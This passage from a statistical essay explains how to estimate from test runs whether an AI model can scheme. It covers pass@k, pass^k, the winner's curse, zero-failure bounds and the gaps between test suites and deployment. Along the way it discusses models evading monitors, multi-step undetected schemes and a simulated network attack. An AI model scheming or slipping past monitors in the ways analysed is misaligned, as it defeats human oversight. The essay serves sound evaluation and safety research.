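Pass@k is therefore a weighted average of the results at every possible cut-off. With k = 1, all cut-offs have equal weight, and the area under the curve is the ordinary mean. Model A's curve is a rectangle with height 1/20 and width 0.2, and model B's is a rectangle with height 1 and width 0.01, so both have an area of 0.01. With k = 10, the weight is 10 at a cut-off of zero but only about 1.3 at a cut-off of 20%, so much of model A's rectangle lies where the weight is small.

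In the last row of the table, model A is again slightly ahead. That row gives the chance that a model succeeds at least once anywhere in the suite, whereas average pass@10 gives the chance of success in a typical scenario. If a single success anywhere would do serious harm, the last row is more relevant, and by that measure the two models are about equally dangerous.

Real results show similar reversals. Dragoi and colleagues trained one small language model by several methods and tested it on five kinds of mathematics problem. Two of the methods, GRPO and GSPO, had almost the same average success rate, 17.9% and 18.0%. GRPO met a 20% cut-off on more problems (22.7% against 20.3%), but GSPO met an 80% cut-off on more (15.4% against 12.0%).

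Tests that grade each run on a scale need another cut-off to decide which runs count as successes. *Claw-Eval* normally passes a run that scores at least 0.75. When its developers raised this cut-off to 0.90, the rank correlation between the new and original model rankings was 0.74, where 1 would mean an identical order.

### Estimating pass@k

Testers don't know p_i. They know that the model succeeded in c of n runs, and they have to estimate from that.

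Pass@k comes from research on computer programming, where a test program can check automatically whether generated code works. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, took it from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues, who generated k programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them worked. That method is noisy because each problem gives only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues, who were testing OpenAI's Codex, generated 200 programs for each of 164 problems and estimated pass@k for every k up to 100 with the formula

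pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The derivation is short:

1. Pick any k of the n runs before looking at the results. These are k independent tries, so the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k.
2. There are C(n, k) ways to pick them. Each has the same chance of containing only failures, so the expected share of all-failure picks is also (1 − p)^k.
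3. Now look at the results. There are n − c failures, so exactly C(n − c, k) picks contain only failures, and their share is C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).
4. Subtract that share from 1 to estimate the chance of at least one success.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average if testers repeated the whole experiment many times. A simpler method is to substitute the observed rate into the definition, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased. When k is above 1, its estimates are too low on average because the curve flattens as the success rate p rises, so an overestimate of p raises the result less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

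*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where a company needs an agent to handle the same request correctly every time. The same counting argument gives its estimator, C(c, k) / C(n, k). In the paper's tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single try, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had had a 61% success rate, pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. The much higher result shows that success rates varied widely between tasks and that the agent could do some of them almost every time. It is easy to confuse pass^k with pass@k. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports the 25% as pass@8, which cannot be right because a model is always at least as likely to succeed once in eight tries as on a single try.

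Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, stress that testers should compute these measures for each task and then average them. Pooling the runs first and calculating pass@10 from the overall rate of 1% would give 9.6% for both model A and model B, and would hide that all of model A's successes come from one scenario.

The formulas also require independent runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as the one by Dragoi and colleagues, describes how treating the many checks on a single program as separate tries violates this requirement. Runs that share a hidden condition also violate it, though less obviously. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that a shared condition can only raise pass^k above its value for independent runs. By the same reasoning, it can only lower pass@k. For example, a model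 might succeed 40% of the time when a certain log file is readable and never otherwise, with the file readable in half of all deployments. Its average success rate is 20%, so the formula for independent tries gives a pass@10 of 89%. But all ten tries take place in the same deployment, so the actual chance of at least one success is just under 50%.

### Three successes in ten attempts

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a result that illustrates the scoring with small numbers. The result measures skill at cyber-attacks, so it is not evidence about scheming. The test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in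 3 of 10 attempts.

With n = 10 and c = 3, the pass@5 estimate is 1 − C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The pass^3 estimate is C(3, 3) / C(10, 3) = 1/120, or about 0.8%.

| k | Estimated pass@k | Estimated pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 70.8% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 91.7% | 0% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

Someone could truthfully say these ten runs show a model that almost always succeeds within five tries, or one that has less than a 1% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The 100% in the bottom row shouldn't be taken literally. The formula returns it because only seven of the ten runs failed, so any eight must include a success. Similarly, the right-hand column contains zeros because only three runs succeeded, so no four could all be successes.

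The 92% is also much less certain than it looks. Milletarì and Kundu derive the estimator's exact variance, which gives a standard error of about 21 percentage points for ten runs and a true success rate of 30%. With two successes instead of three, the estimate would have been 78%, and with one it would have been 50%. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k is especially unstable when k is close to the number of runs.

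Within a month, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, double the earlier single-try rate. The pass@5 estimate rose only from 92% to 100% because it was already near its maximum, while the pass^3 estimate rose twentyfold, from 0.8% to 16.7%. A developer who tracked only pass@5 would have seen little change between the two versions.

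All of these measures count each attempt as a success or a failure and ignore how far the model got before failing. In the April test, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished, so its pass@k is zero for every k. For an inability verdict, a model that regularly gets halfway deserves more concern than one that fails at the first step, even though both score zero.

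### Choosing k means assuming a number of tries

A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@10 of 9.6% and a pass@500 of 99%. These figures describe the same model and differ only in the assumed number of attempts. Under Google DeepMind's cybersecurity rule, which counts a challenge as solved after one success in 75 attempts, this model would pass about half the time.

The right k depends on the deployment. If a failed attempt goes unnoticed and has no consequences, a model may get thousands of attempts. If overseers notice the failure and shut the model down, k is 1. The AISI simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so its pass@5 applies to an attacker who can fail four times and still try again.

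Pass^k is the relevant measure for schemes that require repeated success. If a plan needs fifty undetected acts in a row and the model avoids detection on each one 95% of the time, its chance of completing the plan is 0.95^50, or about 8%. A low pass^k is reassuring about such a plan but irrelevant to one that needs only a single act.

When k is very large, a model can also succeed by luck. Dragoi and colleagues tested a language model on probability problems whose correct answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 tries per problem, the model's pass@k reached 100%, which they attribute to lucky guesses. Similarly, if a monitor misses one careless act in a thousand, even a clumsy model has a pass@5000 of 99%. That score is poor evidence of skill at concealment, and Harding and Sharadin would not count such chance success as an ability. The score may still be an accurate forecast of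 harm, because an act that a monitor misses by chance can do as much damage as one that the model hid well. Anyone who bases an inability verdict on pass@k therefore needs to say whether they are using it to measure skill or the risk of harm.

Pass@k also assumes that something picks out the successful try, which Chen and colleagues compare to an oracle that already knows the answers. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems on a single try and 77.5% when the researchers used the test programs to choose among 100 tries. When they instead chose the program to which the model had given the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. A model that can keep acting until it succeeds needs no oracle, but one that drafts a hundred plans and can carry out only one must recognise the good one, so its chance of success will be well below pass@100.

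The choice of k also affects how testers should set a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. For one of the models that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single try and 0.8 for a hundred, because varied tries are more likely to include one that works. Testers who choose the temperature for single tries and then calculate pass@100 from those runs will underestimate what the model could achieve in a hundred tries.

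Much of the recent work on these measures concerns how dependable agents are as products. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats the single-try rate as a measure of capability and success on every repeated run as a measure of reliability. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many papers that report only pass@1, too often from a single run. Milletarì and Kundu recommend publishing the mean, pass@k and pass^k together, with the uncertainty of each. They compared a language model before and after extra training on about 500 office tasks in five areas of business. Its mean success rate rose in every area, including from 48% to 62% in banking support, but they found no statistically significant difference in pass@5 or pass@20. The training seems mostly to have made the model more dependable at tasks it could already sometimes do. If the ability were dangerous,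 that change would matter most where the model gets only one try.

Hariri and colleagues want to replace pass@k. They estimate each success rate by Bayesian methods, which combine the observed results with a starting assumption, and then average the estimates. They ran eleven models 80 times on four mathematics contests. On one contest, their ranking settled after about 44 runs on average and the pass@k rankings after about 70. On two others, the pass@k rankings often never settled. This is a good reason to prefer their method for ranking models by average skill. But with their default starting assumption, the method ranks models in the same order as the plain average, so it can't separate model A from model B. For an inability verdict, pass@k may be more useful despite being noisier, because it estimates the relevant quantity.

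### The highest observed rate is usually too high

If an inability verdict is a claim about every context, it makes sense to judge the model by its worst result, the scenario in which it schemed most successfully. But testers see only the highest observed success rate, not the highest true rate, and chance probably inflated the rate they see.

Take a model whose true rate is 5% in all twenty scenarios, with ten runs of each. The chance of two or more successes in a particular scenario is

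1 − 0.95^10 − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 = 8.6%.

The chance that this happens in at least one of the twenty scenarios is 1 − (1 − 0.086)^20, or 83.5%. Testers will therefore usually see a highest rate of 20% or more, even though the true rate is 5% in every scenario. About one time in five, they will see 30% or more. The highest observed rate averages about 21%, about four times the true rate. Adding scenarios increases this error, so a developer who tests more thoroughly is more likely to fail its own model by chance.

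Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its expected size when testers choose the best of several candidates:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the spread of the measured scores, and κ is how many spreads above the average the best candidate tends to score (about 1.9 for twenty candidates with bell-shaped noise). The term h² is the proportion of the winner's apparent lead that is real. In the example, every true rate is the same, so h² is 0 and the whole lead is luck. If the scenarios' true rates differ a lot, h² is close to 1 and the correction is small.

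Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the same effect in rankings of language models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, they estimated that the two leading models' shared score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections for first place ranged from about 0.1 to 3.9 points. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. The noise is much greater in a scheming suite with ten runs per scenario than in these benchmarks, where each score came from many tasks.

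Dismissing every high score as luck is the opposite error. Model A succeeds 20% of the time in one scenario. If each scenario is run ten times, A has a 62% chance of succeeding at least twice in that scenario, while model B has only an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice in any one of them. Two successes in the same scenario are therefore decent evidence of a model like A rather than B, but a model with a 5% success rate in every scenario would produce that result even more often than A.

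### Shrinkage, multilevel models and reruns

One remedy is shrinkage, which moves each scenario's observed rate towards the suite's average, and moves it most when the scenario has few runs. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) does this with a beta-binomial model, which treats the starting assumption as a set of imaginary earlier runs. If testers assume 40 imaginary runs with 2 successes (5%), a scenario with 2 successes in 10 real runs gets an estimate of (2 + 2) / (40 + 10) = 8% instead of 20%. With 20 successes in 100 real runs, the estimate would be 15.7%, because the real runs outnumber the imaginary ones.

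A multilevel model estimates from the data how strongly to pull each scenario's result towards the average. The pull is strong if the scenarios give similar results and weaker if they differ widely. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes this as partial pooling, a middle course between treating all items as identical and treating them as unrelated. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) built software for such models at AISI, because tests of advanced systems are expensive and their results fall into groups. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that ignoring these groups biases the estimates, which can make two AI models appear to differ when they don't.

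The groups matter because more runs cannot replace more scenarios. Milletarì and Kundu show that, if the scenarios are random draws from a larger population, the variance of the suite's mean is

v/M + q/(nM),

where v is the variance of the true rates between scenarios and q is the average of p(1 − p). More runs shrink only the second term. In their simulated example of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 runs as unrelated gave 2.5. Applied to contexts like model A's, in which one in twenty has a 20% rate and the rest have none, the formula gives a standard error of almost 1 percentage point however many runs there are. That is as large as the mean itself, because another twenty scenarios might include two such contexts or none. For contexts like model B's, enough runs would reduce the error to almost nothing.

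Shrinkage has a serious drawback in a search for dangerous abilities. It assumes that success rates are broadly similar across scenarios, but a model like A is dangerous because its rate is much higher in one scenario than in the rest. Suppose model A succeeds in 2 of 10 runs of that scenario and in no others. If the starting assumption counts as much as 40 runs at the suite's average of 1%, the estimate for that scenario falls to 4.8%, although the true rate is 20%. A multilevel model that allows for a few extreme scenarios would do better, but twenty scenarios provide little data for estimating how common the extremes are.

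Confirmatory reruns avoid this assumption. Testers run the highest-scoring scenario again and judge it on the new runs alone. Luck in the original runs does not affect the new ones, so the new estimate is unbiased. Xu and colleagues checked their correction on the same principle, by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. For a scheming suite, fifty new runs would separate the two explanations quite well. The chance of six or more successes is 4% if the scenario's true rate is 5%, and 95% if its true rate is 20%. The reruns would increase the total only from 200 runs to 250.

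Rerunning only the highest-scoring scenarios corrects scores that were too high but misses those that were too low. If a model's true success rate in a scenario is 20%, it has an 11% chance of failing all ten first-round attempts, and testers would then never rerun that scenario.

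## How much do repeated failures prove?

When a model fails every run of a scenario, its observed success rate is zero, but its true rate may be well above zero. To judge how much the failures prove, testers ask how high the true rate could be before failing every run became too unlikely to believe.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds of another:

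1. If the true success rate is p, all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)^n.
2. This probability shrinks as p rises. Testers choose a level below which they will no longer put the record down to luck, usually 5%, and look for the rate at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
3. Solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If the true rate were any higher, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.
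4. Since 0.05^(1/n) equals e^(−2.996/n), and e^(−x) is close to 1 − x when x is small, the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Runs, all failures | Upper bound at 95% confidence | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Ten failures are compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. Halving the upper bound on the model's success rate takes about twice as many runs, and one success in 100 runs raises that bound from 3.0% to 4.7%.

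By the same equation, five failures are enough to rule out a success rate of 50%, but ruling out 10% takes 29, 1% takes 299 and 0.1% takes 2,995. A few failures can therefore show that a model can't do something reliably, but it takes many more to show that it can't do it occasionally. How much an unbroken run of failures supports a verdict of inability depends on t, the success rate at which a model counts as having the capability, which developers rarely publish.

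### What the bound means

The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate could be anywhere below it, including zero. "95% confidence" means that a model with a true rate above the limit would produce a record this clean less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit.

To get a probability for the rate itself, testers need a starting assumption. If they start by assuming that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, ten failures give a 95% probability that the rate is below 24%, which is close to the ordinary bound. If they start from the assumption used earlier to illustrate shrinkage (40 imaginary runs with 2 successes), the same ten failures lower that limit to 9%. The 9% figure comes mostly from the imaginary runs, so a developer who reports it should defend the assumption.

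The equal-likelihood assumption also implies that, after n failures, the probability that the next n runs will all fail is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. A developer who has seen 1,000 failures and has no other evidence therefore has roughly even odds of seeing at least one success in the next 1,000 runs.

The bound assumes that every run was scored correctly. Many tests use a second language model as the judge, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against treating a judge's raw scores as the truth when doing statistics. If a judge recognises only 80% of real successes, testers have to divide the bound by 0.8, so 100 apparent failures limit the true success rate to about 3.7% instead of 3.0%. The bound also covers only the conditions that the testers created. It can't correct for scenarios that don't resemble real use, or for an error that affects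 every run alike.

### Eleven scenarios with fifty runs each

Suppose the model fails all 550 runs of a hypothetical suite the same size as Google DeepMind's awareness suite, with 11 scenarios and 50 runs of each. If the runs were independent, the bound would be about 0.5%.

But runs of one scenario have the same task, tools and oversight. If the model fails once because it can't make sense of a tool, it will probably fail the other 49 times for the same reason. The correlation r measures how alike the results of such runs are. It is 0 if the result of one run doesn't help predict the others in its scenario, and 1 if all runs in a scenario have the same result.

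Let σ² be the variance of a single run's result. The sum of m runs in one scenario has variance mσ² from the runs themselves, plus m(m − 1)rσ² from the pairs of runs that tend to agree. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

This is the variance for independent runs multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r, a factor statisticians call the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. With 50 runs per scenario and r = 0.5, the design effect is 25.5, so the 550 runs are about as informative as 22 independent runs.

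| Correlation r | Effective number of runs | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 550 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 93 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 22 | 13% |
| 1 | 11 | 24% |

The 13% is approximate because the design effect comes from the variance of an average, while the chance of seeing only failures also depends on how success rates vary across scenarios. Suppose the model always fails in some scenarios and succeeds about 57% of the time in each of the others. With r = 0.5, the exact bound is then 13.5%. If the success rates instead follow a beta distribution, a smooth curve often used for probabilities, the bound is about 6%, because more scenarios have some chance of success and 50 runs of each would probably have produced a success. Both bounds are more than ten times the figure for independent runs.

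The 0.5% figure is still correct for a narrower claim. If the runs are independent apart from sharing a scenario, testers can say with 95% confidence that the average rate over these eleven scenarios is below 0.5%, and that none of them has a rate above 5.8%. The correlation matters when testers treat the eleven as a sample of a wider set of situations, as they must to conclude that the model cannot scheme.

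It also determines how soon extra runs of the same scenario stop helping. As m grows, the effective number of runs per scenario approaches 1/r and can't exceed it. At r = 0.5 each scenario is worth at most two independent runs:

| Design | Total runs | Effective number | Upper bound at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 scenarios, 10 runs each | 110 | 20 | 13.9% |
| 11 scenarios, 50 runs each | 550 | 21.6 | 13.0% |
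| 11 scenarios, 1,000 runs each | 11,000 | 22 | 12.7% |
| 55 scenarios, 10 runs each | 550 | 100 | 3.0% |

Most of the benefit of repetition comes from the first few runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

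Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature to make its scores steadier. A lower temperature makes answers to the same question more alike, but it can increase the variation between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce. In one of his examples, this triples the smallest variance that testers can achieve. Fifty runs of a scheming scenario at a temperature near zero could be almost identical and so provide little more evidence than one run.

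Extra runs are still useful for questions about a single scenario. A thousand failures limit the success rate in that scenario to at most 0.3%, compared with 5.8% for fifty failures, and the difference matters to anyone looking for the worst case.

Scenarios can also resemble one another. Barrett and colleagues judged that Google DeepMind's eleven awareness tests amounted to about three. If a model failed every run in a suite with that much overlap, and all runs within each of the three groups had to end the same way, the effective number would be three and the bound would be 63%.

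### Error bars for small suites

The most common error bar for a success rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. When every run fails, the formula gives an error bar of zero width, which wrongly implies that even ten failures prove the true rate is exactly 0%.

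In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions. In real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics contest, they also found intervals that had zero width or extended below 0% or above 100%.

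For a single success rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, or a Bayesian interval that starts from the assumption that all rates are equally likely. They find the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is the two-sided relative of the zero-success bound, wider than necessary. All of these methods avoid the absurd result:

| Method | Upper limit after 0 of 10 | Upper limit after 0 of 100 |
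|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | 0% | 0% |
| Zero-success bound (one-sided) | 26% | 3.0% |
| Wilson | 28% | 3.7% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely | 28% | 3.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 31% | 3.6% |

The last three are slightly higher than the zero-success bound because they allow a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one side. The choice among them matters much less than avoiding the usual interval.

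None of the five allows for groups of related questions. For those, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for the tendency of results in the same group to rise or fall together. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the ordinary calculation in effect counted about nine times as many independent questions as the test had. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10.

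Miller's clustered standard errors work well when there are hundreds of groups, but a scheming suite may have four or eleven. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals also missed the true rate too often on small tests. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the groups contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size. The clustered formula also gives a standard error of zero when every run fails.

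In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the design effect on real results. One of the benchmarks, GSM-Symbolic, produces many school mathematics problems from each template by changing the details, much as a developer might build several scheming scenarios in one simulated office. Qiu drew samples of 100 problems and checked how often the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score. It did so 99% of the time when every problem had its own template, but only 51% of the time when all 100 came from ten templates, although the interval was just as wide. Resampling whole templates, a common remedy, raised the 51% to 85%.

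On SWE-bench Verified, the same remedy succeeded 53% of the time with tasks from two software projects and never with tasks from one, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ. Tasks from the same project were only weakly correlated, at about 0.04, but this was enough that 40 tasks, 20 from each of two projects, provided only about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

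Qiu estimates the correlation from other data, such as a small pilot or the published results of earlier systems, and widens the interval accordingly. On the mathematics problems, this brought the share of intervals containing the true single-try score back to between 93 and 98%. For pass@16, the share was only 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten.

A developer whose model has failed every run needs outside information to estimate the correlation r, because the failures alone provide almost no evidence about it. Earlier or stronger models that sometimes succeed on the same scenarios can provide an estimate. It will be rough, since the correlation mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 among the 129 systems that Qiu examined on SWE-bench Verified. It may also be wrong if the new model fails for different reasons than those models did.

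Luettgau and colleagues recommend hierarchical Bayesian models, partly for tests with fewer than 20 results. As a rule of thumb, conventional methods need 20 to 30 results in each group. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with three simpler methods. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning affects performance were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups. When every result is zero, though, even a hierarchical model's estimate of the spread between scenarios depends mostly on its starting assumptions.

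Bayesian models have a practical advantage for verdicts. Luettgau and colleagues ask why a developer with a danger threshold of 25% should consider 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky, and they propose basing decisions on probabilities instead. If all rates were equally likely beforehand, then after ten failures there is a 4% probability that a model's true rate exceeds 25%, a 57% probability that it exceeds 5% and a 90% probability that it exceeds 1%. A developer could call the model incapable based on the first figure, but hardly based on the other two.

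### Failure rates near one in a billion

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Safety rules for flight-critical systems have called for failure probabilities of around one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one system, or 342 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

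Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that the requirements for the most critical software are often at or beyond the limits of what engineers can achieve, and even more often at or beyond the limits of what they can demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that the immediate reason for the work was a requirement of fewer than one failure per billion hours. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concluded that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

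Modelling the inside of a program does not remove the difficulty. An engineer might calculate that two programs, each failing once in 30,000 hours, will fail together about once in a billion hours, if their failures are independent. Checking that assumption means looking for rare joint failures, which would take as much testing as before.

Industry has accepted this limitation and still uses both the software and the tests. *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on digital flight controls, although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software. IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard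 to demonstrate that way.

The arithmetic is at least as discouraging for language models. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task in some tests can cost hundreds of dollars. At $100 a run, 1,000 failures cost $100,000 and establish an upper bound of 0.3%. A bound of one in a million would take three million runs and $300 million. The runs would also have to come from many different scenarios. Even if runs of the same scenario have a correlation of only 0.01, each scenario can provide no more evidence than 100 independent runs, so a bound of one in a billion would require at least 30 million scenarios. A developer who replaces the model three months later can't simply carry the count over to the new one.

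### Is this a fair standard for AI?

One in a billion would be an arbitrary pass mark. Aviation's figure reflects how many hours aircraft fly and how many people die when a critical system fails. Google DeepMind has published no tolerable rate for scheming, and one successful run in a test does not necessarily correspond to a disaster. If a model can do serious harm only by succeeding at many steps without being noticed, testers may need far fewer runs than the aviation figure implies to show that it can't.

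The result's limit on what failures can prove applies equally to AI, because the derivation uses nothing specific to aircraft or conventional software. Someone who concludes from 550 failed runs that a model will never succeed goes beyond the evidence, whatever level of risk would be acceptable.

The usual reply is that a safety case need not rest on testing alone. Many safety regulators have moved from prescribing particular methods to asking developers for such a case. For a model that might scheme, easier versions of the same task can provide further evidence. On the curve that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues use, with a = 1, a model that succeeds half the time at one difficulty succeeds only about 0.09% of the time at a task seven units harder. Testers would need more than 3,000 failures to show so low a rate directly, but far fewer runs to find the difficulty at which the model succeeds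 half the time. However, nobody has checked the shape of the curve that far from the halfway point. A model might also reach the harder goal by a route that avoids the difficulty.

Safeguards can provide further reassurance. If tests show that a scheme succeeds at most once in 1,000 attempts, and monitoring stops 99 out of 100 successful schemes before they do serious harm, then at most 1 in 100,000 attempts would do serious harm. This multiplication is valid only if the 99% was measured on schemes good enough to succeed, because a monitor that catches 99% of clumsy attempts may catch far fewer skilful ones. A case built this way also no longer shows that the model is unable to scheme, since it relies partly on the monitor.

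*Design for Validation* offers a more thorough answer, which is to design a system from the start so that engineers can validate it rigorously and its reliability does not depend directly on quantities they can't measure accurately. This answer is weakest for AI, because developers train language models instead of designing them part by part, and they have no specification of scheming to prove a network correct against. But developers do design the software around the model. An engineer can verify, without running the model, that it has no permission to alter the logs, and that evidence does not weaken when the model is used a billion times.

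## Do the tests cover the situations a deployed model will meet?

The bounds that testers calculate from repeated failures apply only to the situations they sampled, in the proportions they sampled them. Suppose a developer picks 300 coding sessions at random from a company's records and recreates them as tests, and the model tries to scheme and fails every time. With 95% confidence, the model would succeed in fewer than 1% of such sessions. If the company then lets the model handle email too, the bound still holds for coding but doesn't cover email, and running another 300 coding tests wouldn't change that.

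### The operational profile

In software engineering, a system's operational profile lists the kinds of context it meets in use and how often each occurs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. A model's overall success rate in use is the mean of its success rates in each kind of context, weighted by how often that kind occurs. A test suite also produces a weighted mean, but the testers choose the weights, usually by deciding how many scenarios of each kind to build. The two means are certain to agree only if the weights match or the model does equally well in every kind of context.

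*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) repeats an example from that work in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading tasks and 55.2% on another. A user whose work was four-fifths the first kind of task would see a success rate of about 84%, and a user with the opposite mix would see about 62%. Collecting more answers would make both scores more precise but would not show which mix a given user has.

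Developers can estimate the weights from usage logs. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a method that sorts inputs into kinds, counts each kind in the log, and gives every weight as a range. Developers choose only how much the starting assumptions should count. If the assumptions count as much as two sessions, a kind that appears in 3 of 100 logged sessions has a weight between 2.9% and 4.9%, and a kind that never appears has a weight between 0% and 2%. The ranges narrow as the log grows, and the final claim includes the remaining uncertainty.

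### What expert-built suites are good for

Test suites for scheming usually start from experts' ideas about where scheming would be possible, not from usage logs. Zhao distinguishes testing that looks for faults, which favours hard or suspicious cases, from testing that estimates how often a system will fail, which imitates real use. A list of faults is hard to convert into a failure rate. In a classic study of nine IBM products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. A count of solved scenarios has the same weakness, because it gives a context that arises daily the same weight as one that may never arise.

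An inability verdict is a claim about every context, so an expert's search for situations where the model can scheme tests it better than random sampling does. If scheming is feasible in one session out of a thousand, a developer has to sample about 3,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of including one. An expert who foresees the situation can build it directly, and one reliable success there shows that the model can scheme in at least one context, however rare.

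Even if a model fails every scenario the experts wrote, the developer cannot estimate how often it will fail in deployment without knowing how the scenarios relate to real use. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on models from six developers and described the results as what it found when actively looking for misbehaviour. Such a search can show that a behaviour exists, but it does not measure how often it occurs.

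### Three gaps between a suite and deployment

**Contexts that nobody tested.** For a verdict about every context, an omission can only make the model look safer, because adding a context can raise the model's highest success rate but never lower it. An average could move either way. Let u be the share of real use that consists of untested kinds, and b the upper bound on the success rate in the tested kinds. The model might succeed every time in the untested kinds, so its overall rate could be as high as

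(1 − u) × b + u.

With b = 0.5% and u = 2%, the limit is 2.5%. Even unlimited further failures in the tested kinds would reduce it only to 2%.

**Giving tested contexts the wrong weight** can bias an average in either direction, but it does not affect the maximum. Model A from the earlier example succeeds 20% of the time in one of twenty scenarios and never in the others, so its average is 1% with equal weights. If that one scenario represents half of real use, the average is 10%. If it represents one session in 10,000, the average is 0.002%. Experts tend to pick contexts that offer good opportunities to scheme, which raises the average, but they also tend to pick difficult tasks, which lowers it.

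The easiest problem to fix is testing contexts in the wrong proportions. A developer that knows the operational profile, meaning how often each context occurs in deployment, can test rare, suspicious contexts as often as it likes and then reweight the results to match real use. This method, called importance sampling, can't account for untested contexts because they have no results to reweight.

**Deployment can supply what the model lacked in testing.** A model might fail a test because it cannot work out which of its actions anyone reviews, and then be deployed with instructions that include this information. It might lose track of a plan between sessions until the company gives it a memory. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much AI helps people to do harm, lists the conditions most likely to amplify a dangerous capability, including better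 scaffolding, more computation, further training on a specialised task and repeated interaction. Tests without these additions make the model look less capable than the deployed system, so they bias the verdict towards concluding that it cannot scheme.

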